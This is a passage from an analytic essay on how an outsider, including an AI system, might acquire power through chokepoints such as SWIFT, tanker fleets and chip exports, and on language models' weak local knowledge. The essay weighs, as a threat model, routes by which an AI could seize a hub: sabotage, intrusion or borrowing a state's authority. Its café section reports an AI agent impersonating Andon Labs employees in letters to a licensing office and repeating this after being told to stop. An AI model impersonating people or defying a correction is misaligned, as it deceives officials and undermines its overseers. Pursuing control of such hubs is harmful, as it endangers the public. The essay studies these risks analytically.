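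An established hub is hard to replace, because a bank gains nothing by moving to a better system that other banks don't use. Farrell and Newman think the important global networks have become less evenly balanced over time, although Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two international relations theorists, expected global networks to become more balanced.

Firms build hubs for profit or convenience, but the government of the country where a hub has its offices and computers can give it orders. The government can demand records of what passes through the hub, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a central observer could watch everyone. It can also order the hub to refuse someone service, which they call the chokepoint effect.

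To do either, a state needs jurisdiction, meaning physical or legal authority over the hub. It also needs suitable domestic institutions, such as a law that compels companies to obey and an agency that enforces it.

The internet shows why institutions matter, because when Farrell and Newman wrote, the United States could watch the network much more easily than it could exclude anyone from it. Much of the world's traffic passes through American companies, and the US government has used this to spy on a huge scale. Michael Hayden, a former director of the National Security Agency, called it "a home game for us". But the government then had few legal means of making these companies cut foreigners off, and several administrations had believed that an open internet served American interests.

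### SWIFT

SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, carries the messages in which banks tell each other to make payments, but does not move the money itself. European and American banks founded it in 1973, partly because they feared depending on a system the future Citibank was building. They put the headquarters near Brussels to avoid choosing between London and New York. By 2016 SWIFT served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

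In 1992 an international body that fights money laundering asked for access to SWIFT's records. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone operator. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed the data and SWIFT complied. It could hardly refuse, because it kept a copy of its records in Virginia. When the arrangement became public years later, some European politicians objected, but their governments came to accept it as long as the Americans shared what they found.

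This gave the Treasury an excellent view of payments, but it didn't automatically understand what it saw. SWIFT carries 6.5 billion messages a year, or about 18 million a day. If a program wrongly flagged one message in a thousand as suspicious, investigators would get 18,000 false leads daily. An investigator who already has a suspect's name can follow the payments to people previously unknown to investigators, but the first name may have to come from an informant or a captured telephone.

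The exclusion of Iranian banks in 2012 required even less local knowledge. SWIFT's 2010 annual report stated that 19 Iranian banks and another 25 institutions used the network. Congress authorised the president in 2012 to punish anyone providing financial messaging services to Iran's central bank, according to Dubowitz's *SWIFT Sanctions* (2018), a memo from a Washington think tank that campaigns for sanctions. The European Union, which had legal authority over SWIFT's headquarters, banned the service in March, and SWIFT disconnected as many as 30 banks. Farrell and Newman doubt that the EU would have acted without American pressure, because it had no equivalent of the US Treasury's sanctions office.

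*Employment Effects of Economic Sanctions in Iran* (Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Nisticò, 2021) compared industries whose exposure to imports changed by different amounts and found that the 2012 sanctions reduced manufacturing employment. The estimate covers all of that year's sanctions, including a European ban on Iranian oil, so it cannot isolate the effect of cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT.

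Better evidence on payments alone comes from emerging Europe. Most banks send money abroad through a correspondent bank, a larger foreign bank that holds an account for them. In *Global Payment Disruptions and Firm-Level Exports*, De Haas, Kirschenmann and Schultz (2022) studied banks in the region that lost their correspondents when regulators enforced financial crime rules more strictly. Companies that borrowed from those banks began to export less. Many of the companies had presumably done nothing wrong, but it is cheaper for a correspondent to drop a whole bank than to investigate all of that bank's customers. Cutting off access to payments therefore works without local knowledge, but it becomes indiscriminate.

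Iran's banks returned to SWIFT under the 2015 deal that limited Iran's nuclear programme. In 2018 President Trump abandoned the deal and restored the sanctions. The EU opposed the move, but after American threats SWIFT again removed the main Iranian banks, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system. Farrell and Newman suggest that in 2012 the United States might have struggled to act alone against united European opposition. The events of 2018 suggest that it could achieve a good deal despite EU opposition by threatening the people who ran SWIFT.

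The next country targeted was Russia. Western governments decided on 26 and 27 February 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, to bar some Russian banks from SWIFT, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago. Global Finance reports that the European Commission named seven banks in March, including VTB, the country's second largest, and added Sberbank, the largest, in May.

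Russia had anticipated its exclusion from SWIFT. IESE Insight, a Spanish business school's magazine, traces Russia's own messaging system to 2014, when Western governments threatened to exclude the country over Crimea. China had started work on a payment system in 2012, after the ban on Iran. These systems are still poor substitutes. *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System* (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023) found that some alternatives had caught on domestically but none had gained broad use across borders. Still, each time a state uses a hub as a weapon, it reveals the threat to other countries and gives them reason to prepare.

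### Who owns the large companies

An outsider might also look for chokepoints among the owners of companies. In *The network of global corporate control*, Vitali, Glattfelder and Battiston (2011) took 43,060 transnational corporations from a 2007 database and traced their shareholders, the shareholders of those shareholders, and so on. The resulting network had about 600,000 companies and shareholders and a million ownership ties.

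They then had to turn ownership into control. Under the usual rule, anyone with more than half of a company's shares controls it completely. If A owns 60 per cent of B, and B owns 60 per cent of C, then A controls C completely but has a claim to only 36 per cent of its value. Control can therefore be much more concentrated than wealth.

Vitali and colleagues found that 737 holders, 0.61 per cent of the total, had 80 per cent of the control over the corporations' value, measured by revenue. Revenue itself was less concentrated, with the top 4.35 per cent accounting for 80 per cent of it. Nearly 40 per cent of the control belonged to 147 corporations in a tightly connected core whose members largely owned one another. Most firms in the core were financial. Two other ways of estimating control gave similar results.

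One objection is that owning shares is not the same as controlling a company, since investment firms often buy shares for the return and have little wish to run the business. Vitali and colleagues reply that there is some evidence to the contrary, and that the top holders could at least exert considerable control through votes or private conversations. They also say that no study had shown whether the core had ever acted as a bloc.

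The objection is strong. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, shares give formal authority, while managers who know the business often have real authority. A fund with stakes in thousands of companies cannot know enough about each to overrule its managers on most matters. It can vote against a merger or help remove a director, which may be enough to stop something, but it would need people who understood the companies to run them differently. An outsider can learn from the study where formal authority over big business lies, and anyone who can buy the database can draw up the list. The outsider would still have to acquire the shares or win over the people who vote them.

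### Tankers under new flags

Even after a bank is sanctioned, its country can keep trading through ships, refineries and small firms that are not yet on any sanctions list. Russia sells much of its oil through a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers that operate without Western insurance and often have obscure owners. KSE Institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), compiled in Kyiv, counts 184 of these ships operating in October 2026. They carried 3.6 million of the roughly 5.4 million barrels of oil and oil products that Russia exported by sea each day. The destination was unknown for 47 per cent of their shipments.

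The details change from month to month. Every ship has to register with a country and fly its flag. Since December 2025, 41 tankers have carried Russian oil under the flag of Equatorial Guinea. Twenty of them had switched from the flag of Cameroon or Sierra Leone, and 12 of the 41 have already changed flags again, mostly to Russia's.

At least one government had already put sanctions on 40 of those 41 ships, so this is less of a victory for long-tail knowledge than it looks. Wickenden et al. (2026) calculate in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that tankers under sanctions carried 60 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Enforcers had identified the ships, but the ships kept sailing because they could do without most of what the enforcers could withhold. China and India were the largest known buyers. Ships managed by Chinese and Russian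 firms carried 65 per cent of the fleet's exports, and 78 of the tankers had Russian insurance.

Many of the ships no longer hide their link to Russia. Russian-flagged tankers delivered 47 per cent of the shadow fleet's Russian oil in October 2026, up from 6 per cent a year earlier, while the number of shadow vessels flying false flags fell from 112 to 40. The Insider's *More than 100 “shadow fleet” oil tankers have switched to the Russian* (2026) reports that 107 tankers have joined the Russian register since the start of 2025, most of them already under sanctions. A Russian flag reveals whose oil is on board, but it also protects the ship, because a navy may board a ship that has no valid flag, whereas stopping a Russian one risks a confrontation with Russia.

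Some sanctions evasion does depend on missing information. The EU bans oil products made from Russian crude, but once a refinery has mixed crude from several countries, nobody can easily tell which country's crude went into a particular litre of diesel. Twelve shipments from refineries that process Russian crude reached EU ports in October, up from seven in September.

Wickenden reports that Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels that month, the most since December 2022. Volumes barely changed from September, so the rise came from higher prices. Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz probably contributed, in which case closing one chokepoint offset some of the effect of sanctions applied through another. Sanctions still cost Russia money and could cost it more. Tankers with owners or insurers in the G7 and allied countries carried 37 per cent of Russia's seaborne oil, and a fully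 enforced price cap of $30 a barrel, with lower caps on oil products, would have cut its seaborne oil revenue by a quarter.

Farrell and Newman wrote that their argument does not fit the oil market well, because it has many buyers and sellers and no single point of control. Force has worked better at individual ports. Tuapse, on the Black Sea, was Russia's fourth-largest port for oil products before the invasion, but after months of drone attacks it has exported none since August.

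### Rented chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese laboratories could still train models on them by renting time in overseas data centres. A tanker eventually has to enter a port, whereas a company in Beijing can use a chip in Malaysia without moving it. Chinese laboratories may also have bought some chips outright through foreign subsidiaries, according to Quartz (2026).

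The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November, is meant to close the gap. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. The bureau thinks chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil are more likely to end up somewhere else, so exports to those countries also need a licence unless the buyer is American.

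The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. The rule adds together the capacity of data centres that share work over a network. It also covers a centre that takes on such customers long after receiving the chips.

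No government office can know who ultimately owns every customer of every data centre. The rule therefore requires data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate who owns their customers, including indirectly. The government acquires this knowledge when it needs it by threatening firms, which could lose their supply of chips if they fail to investigate. But firms are biased informants, because they have an incentive not to discover that a valuable customer is Chinese.

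Officials also have to act on what they learn. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes the government as saying that it began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 the treasury secretary complained that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict these sales. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. On that account, officials had suspicions well before they acted on them.

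Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so nobody can yet say how well the rule works.

### Making a target obey

A state that controls a hub can cut off access to it, which gives the state strong power over anyone without a good substitute. The state can also see much of what passes through the hub, but these two uses conflict, because a bank cut off from SWIFT no longer sends messages for the Treasury to read.

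Making a target do something specific is much harder. The best example of success is Iran between 2012 and 2015. Its foreign minister, Javad Zarif, treated the return to SWIFT as a priority in the nuclear talks, and Iran made concessions to get it. But Iran also faced many other sanctions, and the other side had something to offer in return. When the United States restored the sanctions in 2018, it did not get the settlement it wanted, and in 2026 it went to war with Iran instead. Russia has not given up its war in Ukraine to regain access to SWIFT.

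Older cases of financial pressure are no more encouraging. Cipriani and colleagues note that the United Nations froze the Taliban's assets in 1999 and 2000, largely to make them hand over Osama bin Laden, but they never did. South Africa did end apartheid, but by one estimate sanctions cost its economy less than 0.25 per cent of national income a year, and scholars still dispute how much sanctions contributed to the change. Neither country lost access to a payment network, so these cases are weak evidence of what a stronger measure could achieve.

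A hub can stop a payment, but a few leaders decide whether to end a war, and they may suffer much less than their subjects. To predict what would change their minds, an outsider has to judge their intentions, which Israel's analysts failed to do in Gaza. Lists of banks and payment records help only a little in judging intentions.

### Getting hold of a hub

The United States and the EU already had legal authority over SWIFT or over the people who ran it. Albuquerque had to capture his ports first, and an AI system or any other outsider without a state's backing would also have to gain control of a hub before using it.

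Asking a payment network to disconnect a bank is unlikely to be enough. From 2004, human rights groups urged SWIFT to disconnect banks that belonged to Myanmar's military rulers, but SWIFT refused, saying that no EU law required it.

An outsider could try sabotage. Farrell and Newman recount that in 2008 a ship's anchor cut two undersea cables near Egypt, and large parts of South Asia and the Middle East lost internet access. That took no legal authority or local knowledge. But sabotage harms everyone who uses the network, including the saboteur's friends, and engineers start repairing the damage at once. An intruder in SWIFT's computers could perhaps block one country's banks for a while. To keep them out for years, the intruder would need SWIFT's staff to keep cooperating and other banks to keep trusting the system.

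The campaign against Iran suggests a third way, which is to borrow the authority of a state. United Against Nuclear Iran, a private group that prominent American policymakers had started in the 2000s, had no power over SWIFT. On 30 January 2012 it wrote to SWIFT demanding the exclusion of Iranian banks. Three days later a Senate committee approved sanctions against SWIFT if it refused, and by mid-March SWIFT was removing the banks. Governments were already worried about Iran's nuclear programme, so the group was asking for the kind of action they wanted. It needed very good contacts in Washington but none in Iran.

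## A test of language models on 526 American counties

The text that companies use to train language models often mentions SWIFT and the large Iranian banks, but it may mention the consulting firm that a small county hired to review its zoning only once, in a local newspaper, or never. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well, and some of the facts in that text end up stored in the weights. A model with a search tool can also look up a local fact when somebody asks.

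An outsider that relies on a language model starts with the knowledge stored in the model. Searching the web is the least risky way to acquire more when needed, because reading a public web page alerts nobody in the county.

### Rare facts in a model's weights

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how much a model's stored knowledge of a fact depends on how often the fact appears in its training data. For each trivia question, they counted the training documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where Dante was born. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights, got about 25 per cent of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55 per cent when there were 10,000. The researchers also trained a smaller model with and without the relevant documents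 for certain questions. It did worse on those questions without the documents, so the link is probably causal. They estimated that a model like BLOOM would need more than five million times as many weights to match people on the rarest questions.

In their survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) attribute the pattern to how models are trained. A rare fact changes the weights only slightly, and later text on more common subjects tends to overwrite the change. A model can also do well on average by predicting whatever is typical, for example that a person born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant, but it will then be wrong about unusual cases. British officials in south-eastern Nigeria made a similar mistake when they looked for chiefs in villages that had none.

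Models have improved a great deal since Kandpal's study, and their main obstacle may now be recalling facts rather than storing them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it when given the passage that led up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it without the passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but the best models could not recall 25 to 33 per cent of them without reasoning first. Rare facts were almost as likely to be stored as popular ones but much harder to recall. Reasoning step by step let models recall 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly.

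A model may therefore have more local knowledge than a quick question reveals. But facts from Wikipedia are not very obscure, and reasoning cannot supply a name that never appeared in the training text. *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (2026) reports that reasoning raised the share of English-language facts known to Gemma-4-12B, a fairly small model, from 10.0 to only 11.7 per cent, and that about three-quarters remained unknown.

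Engineers can also store rare facts separately from the ability to reason. In *Pretraining with hierarchical memories*, Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues (2026) sorted training documents by topic and gave each topic its own block of weights. Their system fetches the blocks that fit a question and attaches them to a small model that handles language and common knowledge. Text on other topics does not alter a block, so it is more likely to retain rare facts. In one test, a model with 1.4 billion weights had to give the atomic numbers of chemical elements. For the elements that people write about least, it was right 17 per cent of the time without the extra blocks and 83 per cent with them.

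Unlike the facts of district politics, atomic numbers are the same everywhere and easy to check. But engineers can add new blocks after training, including blocks made from private records. An outsider that obtained a district's files could perhaps give a model lasting knowledge of them. That would make local knowledge more transferable in Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's sense, though someone would still have to write it down first.

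### The county questions

The most detailed test of what models know about small places is a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, that Gao, Xu and Thebault-Spieker (2026) describe in *LOCALBENCH*. It has 14,782 questions about 526 counties in 49 American states, from three kinds of source:

- Census tables and other official statistics supplied 6,120 questions. Half have a number as the answer, such as how many public libraries a county had in 2022. The other half compare two counties, for example by unemployment rate.
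- Local forums on the website Reddit supplied 4,000. The instructions for writing them gave as a good example the question of which fungus, linked to bird droppings, had raised a health concern in Honolulu.
- Local news from 2020 and 2021 supplied 4,662. One question is in what year a research programme began monitoring Sperry Glacier in Montana. The answer is 2005.

An AI model wrote the forum and news questions from the original text, and another model filtered them. Numerical answers had to be within 2 per cent of the official figure. A third model graded the other answers and agreed with human graders on 96 per cent of a sample of 200.

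Gao and colleagues tested 11 models but count them as 13 because they ran two both with and without web search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. "Narrative" is their term for questions whose answer is not a number.

| System | Narrative questions | Numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 56.8 | 12.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.5 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.0 | 6.2 |
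| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 43.7 | 8.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.2 | 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 35.6 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3 235B | 27.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 22.9 | 3.1 |

The numerical scores are very low, but they matter less than the narrative ones. Hardly anyone who has lived in a county for forty years could give its average commuting time to within 2 per cent, and an outsider who needs the figure can download the official table. GPT-4.1 with search still missed about five in six of these questions, which is more surprising because the figures are public.

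Gao and colleagues blame the basic design of current models, partly because larger models did not reliably do better. In the Qwen family, the narrative score was about the same at 14 billion weights as at 235 billion. That is weak evidence for a claim about all current models, and other tests of rare facts have found that larger models do considerably better.

### What search added

Search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points, to 56.8, and lowered GPT-4.1's from 47.0 to 35.6. The summary of results reports a 13.6 per cent improvement for Gemini and an 11.4 per cent reduction for the "GPT series", which is GPT-4.1 alone. Both figures are differences in percentage points, and the one for Gemini is misleading because it compares Gemini 2.5 Pro with search to a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, without it (43.2). On numerical questions, by contrast, search added 9.3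 points for GPT-4.1 and nothing for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Gao and colleagues suggest that models differ in how well they filter out poor web pages and handle pages that contradict their stored knowledge. They also think search results can make a model less certain. Both models answered every narrative question without search, but left 7 to 8 per cent unanswered with it. Unanswered questions cannot explain all of GPT-4.1's decline, however, because it was right on only about 38 per cent of the questions it answered. Each model also used its own company's search service, so the service may be partly responsible.

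Search tools can also be less accurate on rare subjects. Many of them convert each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then look for similar lists. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared such tools with ordinary keyword search. On the rare subjects in one set of questions, keyword search put the answer among its top ten results 62.6 per cent of the time, compared with 55.0 per cent for the best standard meaning-based tool. The meaning-based tool was far ahead on common subjects, and the two were about equal on rare subjects in a second set of questions. Names that look alike, such as John X and John XIX, are particularly difficult, and a district may have several people with the same surname. Special training raised another meaning-based tool from 52.3 to 74.5 per cent on the first set's rare subjects, so the weakness can be reduced.

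### Town and country

The benchmark contains 6,823 questions on urban counties, 4,166 on suburban ones and 3,793 on rural ones, but Gao and colleagues do not report accuracy for each group. In a later study, *Is Your Chatbot a Tourist or a Townie?*, two of them, Gao and Thebault-Spieker (2026), found that models did better on urban areas when the questions came from news and worse when they came from social media. They attribute the weaker rural results to a lack of data and the weaker urban results to slang and complicated conversations. Overall, the models did better on questions from informal posts than on those from edited news.

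Models also did better on concrete, physical questions than on those about relationships within a community. An outsider would probably want to know about such relationships, but the original benchmark uses the label "relational" loosely. It covers facts such as average household size and the number of votes cast in 2020, which don't show who trusts whom.

### Newer models with more searches

The county test used models from 2024 and 2025. Gao and colleagues limited each answer to 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, and the models that searched used a single built-in tool rather than carrying out a long investigation. A more recent test comes closer to what an outsider would do. For *CIVI*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,097 multiple-choice questions from official web pages in the United States, Canada and Australia, on topics such as fees, deadlines and eligibility for benefits.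 Ten models could each run up to three rounds of searches and open ten pages.

The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 78.3 per cent of the questions correctly. Five volunteers with a search engine and unlimited time averaged 92.7 per cent on a sample of 150 questions. The models averaged 65.6 per cent on questions about national government and 56.7 per cent on questions about local government. GPT-5.4 was an exception, scoring slightly higher on local questions than on national ones. It searched for 93 per cent of the local questions and only 40 per cent of the national ones, so it may have made up for weaker stored knowledge by searching more. But Claude Haiku 4.5 searched almost every time and still scored 22.5 points lower on local questions than on national ones.

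Liu and colleagues then gave each model the correct page for every question it had got wrong, and the models failed again on fewer than 5 per cent of these questions. In 72.1 per cent of the original failures, the model had either not searched or not found the page. The models could mostly understand local rules once they had them, and volunteers could find the pages, judging by their scores. This favours the on-demand side, because more thorough searching should close much of the gap. Newer models are already in use.

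A plan that depends on several facts needs higher accuracy than these scores suggest. If a plan needs ten local facts and errors are independent, an outsider that is right about each fact 78 per cent of the time has about a 9 per cent chance of getting all ten right. At the volunteers' 93 per cent, the chance is about 47 per cent. An outsider would have to check the most important facts or choose a plan that would work despite a few mistakes.

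### Two accounts of the same fact

Sources often disagree about local facts, and a search that stops at the first answer may miss the disagreement. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which web sources disagree. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August. Pan and colleagues put the questions to 32 models without search. The best model gave both accounts for 52.4 per cent of the questions, gave only one for 45.3 per cent, and failed outright on 2.4 per cent, so a test with one correct answer per question would have missed most of its errors.

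Larger models gave both accounts more often. In the Qwen3.5 family, the share rose from 1.7 per cent for a model with 2 billion weights to 32.3 per cent for one with 397 billion. Models also gave both more often when more documents supported the less common account. In a land quarrel, that account may well belong to the family that lost or has no lawyer to write things down. An outsider who has only the winners' version might never think to ask the losers. Cortés had a similar problem at Cholula, because the Tlaxcalans had told him what to expect before he arrived.

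### County facts and the facts that power needs

Some of the county questions resemble those an outsider would ask, such as which firm won a contract or which programme a city has suspended. The answers may show where money goes and whom officials trust. Knowing about last month's health scare could also help a stranger pass for a resident and ask further questions without attracting notice, though passing for a resident takes more than facts. Gao, Cranshaw and Thebault-Spieker (2025) found in *A Turing Test for ''Localness''* that models' answers about places often struck people as "researched" and lacking the personal anecdotes that residents include. Newer models may be more convincing.

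In other ways, the county questions are a poor guide to the knowledge needed for power. The rules for the forum and news questions excluded the names of individuals, matters of opinion and anything with more than one valid answer. These rules protected people's privacy and made grading possible, but they also ruled out asking who settles land quarrels in a district or which of two rival traders the police listen to.

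The county test also covers mostly facts that people have little reason to lie about, such as a fungus in Honolulu. A village chief, by contrast, may well lie about grain. William Fraser, the British official who interviewed the exile Harak Dev Joshi before the invasion of Kumaon, trusted him on statistics but distrusted him on politics, and most of the facts in the county test are of the kind Fraser would have trusted him on.

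The low scores therefore give Lee less support than they seem to. Lee's argument is about knowledge in people's heads and private databases, but every answer in these tests came from something already published, so even a perfect score would not have refuted it. A county clerk could probably have answered many of the questions in one telephone call, but none of the models could telephone anyone, or hire somebody to go and look as the AI agent running a café in Stockholm could.

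## An AI agent running a café in Stockholm, 2026

Andon Labs is a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run and watches what goes wrong. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, it began with a vending machine in the office of the AI developer Anthropic and moved on to shops and cafés within a year. For its Stockholm café, the company found premises in the Vasastan neighbourhood, then gave the lease and some starting money to an agent it calls Mona. Mona's mission was to run the café profitably, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune (2026). Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, adds that Mona was supposed to be friendly and to work out the operational details itself.

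Mona first ran on Google's Gemini, so it started with what that model had learned about Sweden and cafés from its training text. It had never seen the kitchen or the street. But it was less of an outsider than Cortés or the CIA, because Andon Labs had already chosen the site and formally employed everyone who worked there. One of the company's employees also lived nearby and looked after the cash register and technical equipment.

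### Permits, electricity and baristas

Mona turned the lease into a prioritized list of tasks, including registering the food business, getting the landlord's approval and paying a $13,000 deposit on time, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, which draws on a 4 May post by Andon Labs. Mona then arranged an internet connection and signed a three-year electricity contract, according to Qahwa World's *Sweden Experiments With a Café Run by an AI Manager*. It opened accounts with wholesalers for bread and pastries. It also obtained permits for serving food and for outdoor seating, according to *Meet Mona* (2026), an Associated Press report in Daily Sabah.

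The café opened on 18 April. A screen on the wall tracks the café's money since 15 March, so if Mona started work then, preparing the café took about five weeks.

Mona did all this without inside information from anyone in Stockholm. The Northern Voices' *When Your Boss Is a Bot* points out that the city publishes guidance for people opening a café, and that a food business has to register before it opens. Wholesalers want new customers, so they explain how to become one. When Mona got an official step wrong, the office told it. Its application for outdoor seating included a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police sent the sketch back for revision. Mona eventually got the permit, so the mistake added one round of paperwork.

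Knowing the rules would not have been enough for any step that required BankID, the electronic identification that Swedes use for banking and official business. An AI agent cannot hold a BankID, so a human would have had to apply. The police accepted the seating application online without one.

According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, Mona also recognised that it needed a person to make the coffee. Within days of receiving the lease, it had advertised on LinkedIn and Indeed. In Nextgov's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), the barista Kajetan Grzelczak recalls reading in the first line of the advertisement that an AI was doing the hiring. About 30 people applied, some with doctorates. Mona passed over the applicants with doctorates and interviewed Grzelczak, who had made coffee for four years, on a video call in which it was only a voice.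 Mona hired two baristas and instructed them through Slack, a workplace messaging service.

Grace doubted that people would give an AI the trust and employment that a person's power depends on. Thirty people applied to work at the café, which is some evidence that people will at least take orders from an AI that openly says it is one. However, they weren't trusting it with much, because an ordinary company backed their wages.

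### Eggs for a kitchen with no stove

The daily running of the café went much worse. In the first week of stocking up, Mona ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. When the baristas said they could not cook them, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who quotes the company's account, also reports that Mona bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches because the fresh tomatoes kept spoiling. The baristas put Mona's strangest purchases on a shelf in view of customers and called it the Hall of Shame. The shelf held 6,000 napkins, 3,000 nitrile gloves and nine litres of coconut milk.

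The clearest case of missing local knowledge is Mona's order of eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Nobody had published that the kitchen lacked one, but anyone who had stood in it knew, and either barista could have told Mona within minutes. Mona apparently did not ask before ordering. It made a similar mistake when it arranged a delivery for 5 a.m. on a Sunday without considering that the driver had no key or door code. Both facts were easy to acquire on demand, but it was hard to notice that the plans depended on them.

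Hanna Petersson, a member of the company's technical staff, blames much of the over-ordering on Mona's limited context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. When an earlier order drops out of the window, she told the Associated Press, Mona "completely forgets what she has ordered in the past". That would explain why Mona placed ten orders with one supplier of disposable goods within 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees. It may also explain why Mona booked an event for 150 people without telling the staff, and why it ordered too much bread on some days and none on others, when the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. It does not explain the eggs, or the canned tomatoes that, by the company's own account, Mona bought on purpose to solve a problem.

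Poor memory matters for learning on demand because an outsider who forgets a fact must learn it again. American units in Afghanistan lost what they had learned roughly once a year, when their staff went home, while Mona could lose new information within days. This failure is probably the easiest to repair, because requiring the agent to read a list of past orders before placing a new one would prevent many of the duplicates.

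Other mistakes had more to do with scheduling. Mona missed its main wholesaler's ordering deadline five times and had to place expensive emergency orders with a grocery delivery service. One arrived at five in the morning, and a barista came in on his day off to receive it.

### What the staff could correct

The baristas caught errors they could see or touch. Grzelczak told Mona that sandwiches made in advance went bad before anyone bought them, and Mona agreed to stop having them made ahead. When he also asked for a proper sandwich fridge, Mona checked the price and bought a cheaper cold plate instead. The staff supplied facts and Mona made the decisions, which worked tolerably well because the baristas wanted nearly the same thing as their manager.

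They could not easily catch what Mona sent to people outside the café. After a mistake, it often sent suppliers several emails with the subject line "EMERGENCY". It also wrote to the alcohol licensing office in the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that officials would answer a human sooner. Somebody told it to stop, but it did it again in a different colleague's name.

Ignorance does not explain those emails. The guess that officials reply faster to a human may well be right, and an agent that knew more about the office could have written a more convincing forgery. If the office caught a real applicant doing this, the applicant might lose the licence, and an outsider with something to hide might lose much more.

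Willison thinks such experiments are unethical because they take time from police officers and suppliers who never agreed to take part, and wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. Mona often learned by acting first and letting somebody else find the error, so part of the burden of its learning fell on other people.

There is less evidence of gullibility at the café than in the company's earlier work. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recalls that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run vending machine, for which Andon Labs had supplied the hardware and software integration, into giving away its entire stock. At the café, Mona sold 300 coffee vouchers to a customer who wanted to treat strangers. He paid $952 in advance, or about $3.17 a cup. A startup also paid $317 to have a pastry named after it for three months.

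### The accounts

The café took in 44,000 kronor, about $4,700, in its first two weeks. If that total includes the vouchers and the pastry, those two deals brought in more than a quarter of it.

Later in May, the Associated Press reported in AJC's *The barista is human* (2026) that the café had made more than $5,700 in sales since opening and had less than $5,000 left of a budget of over $21,000. Much of the money had gone on one-time setup costs. If the landlord's deposit came out of the same budget, it would have taken more than half, and tenants normally get deposits back. The early losses therefore probably make Mona look worse than it was.

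The café's finances were harder to excuse in June. When Nextgov's reporter visited, the screen showed 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000, a loss of almost 94 per cent in under three months. Nextgov converts the starting sum to about $28,000, more than the Associated Press reported, perhaps because Andon Labs had added money between the two reports.

By then the company had replaced Gemini with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to compare how the two managed the business. Grzelczak noticed that the earlier Mona had been relaxed about everything, while the new one checked stock down to the box and asked why a table had not ordered cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them some. These are sensible questions from a manager who cannot see the room. On the day of the visit, however, the café had no cinnamon buns because Mona had not ordered any, and most of the rest of the menu was missing too.

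The café had not made a profit by 12 November, when Tuutti (2026) published *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*. On most days it recorded fewer than ten purchases, and on many of those days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. The café had so little money left in June that it presumably stayed open only because Andon Labs kept paying.

A café with ten customers a day cannot make money, however accurately its manager orders supplies. Business Today's *Meet Mona the AI running a real cafe in Stockholm* (2026) describes few passers-by and a sign that is easy to miss. Andon Labs chose the street, so Mona is not to blame for the lack of passers-by. A manager who walked to work would probably have noticed the problem with the sign. But no barista or official could have told Mona in March whether the neighbourhood wanted another café. The company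 had to open one to find out, just as Sony had to sell the Walkman to learn whether people wanted it.

Many people have lost their savings on cafés, and nobody ran a similar café on the same street with a human manager, so it is impossible to say how much of this café's loss came from having an AI in charge.

### The San Francisco shop and newer models

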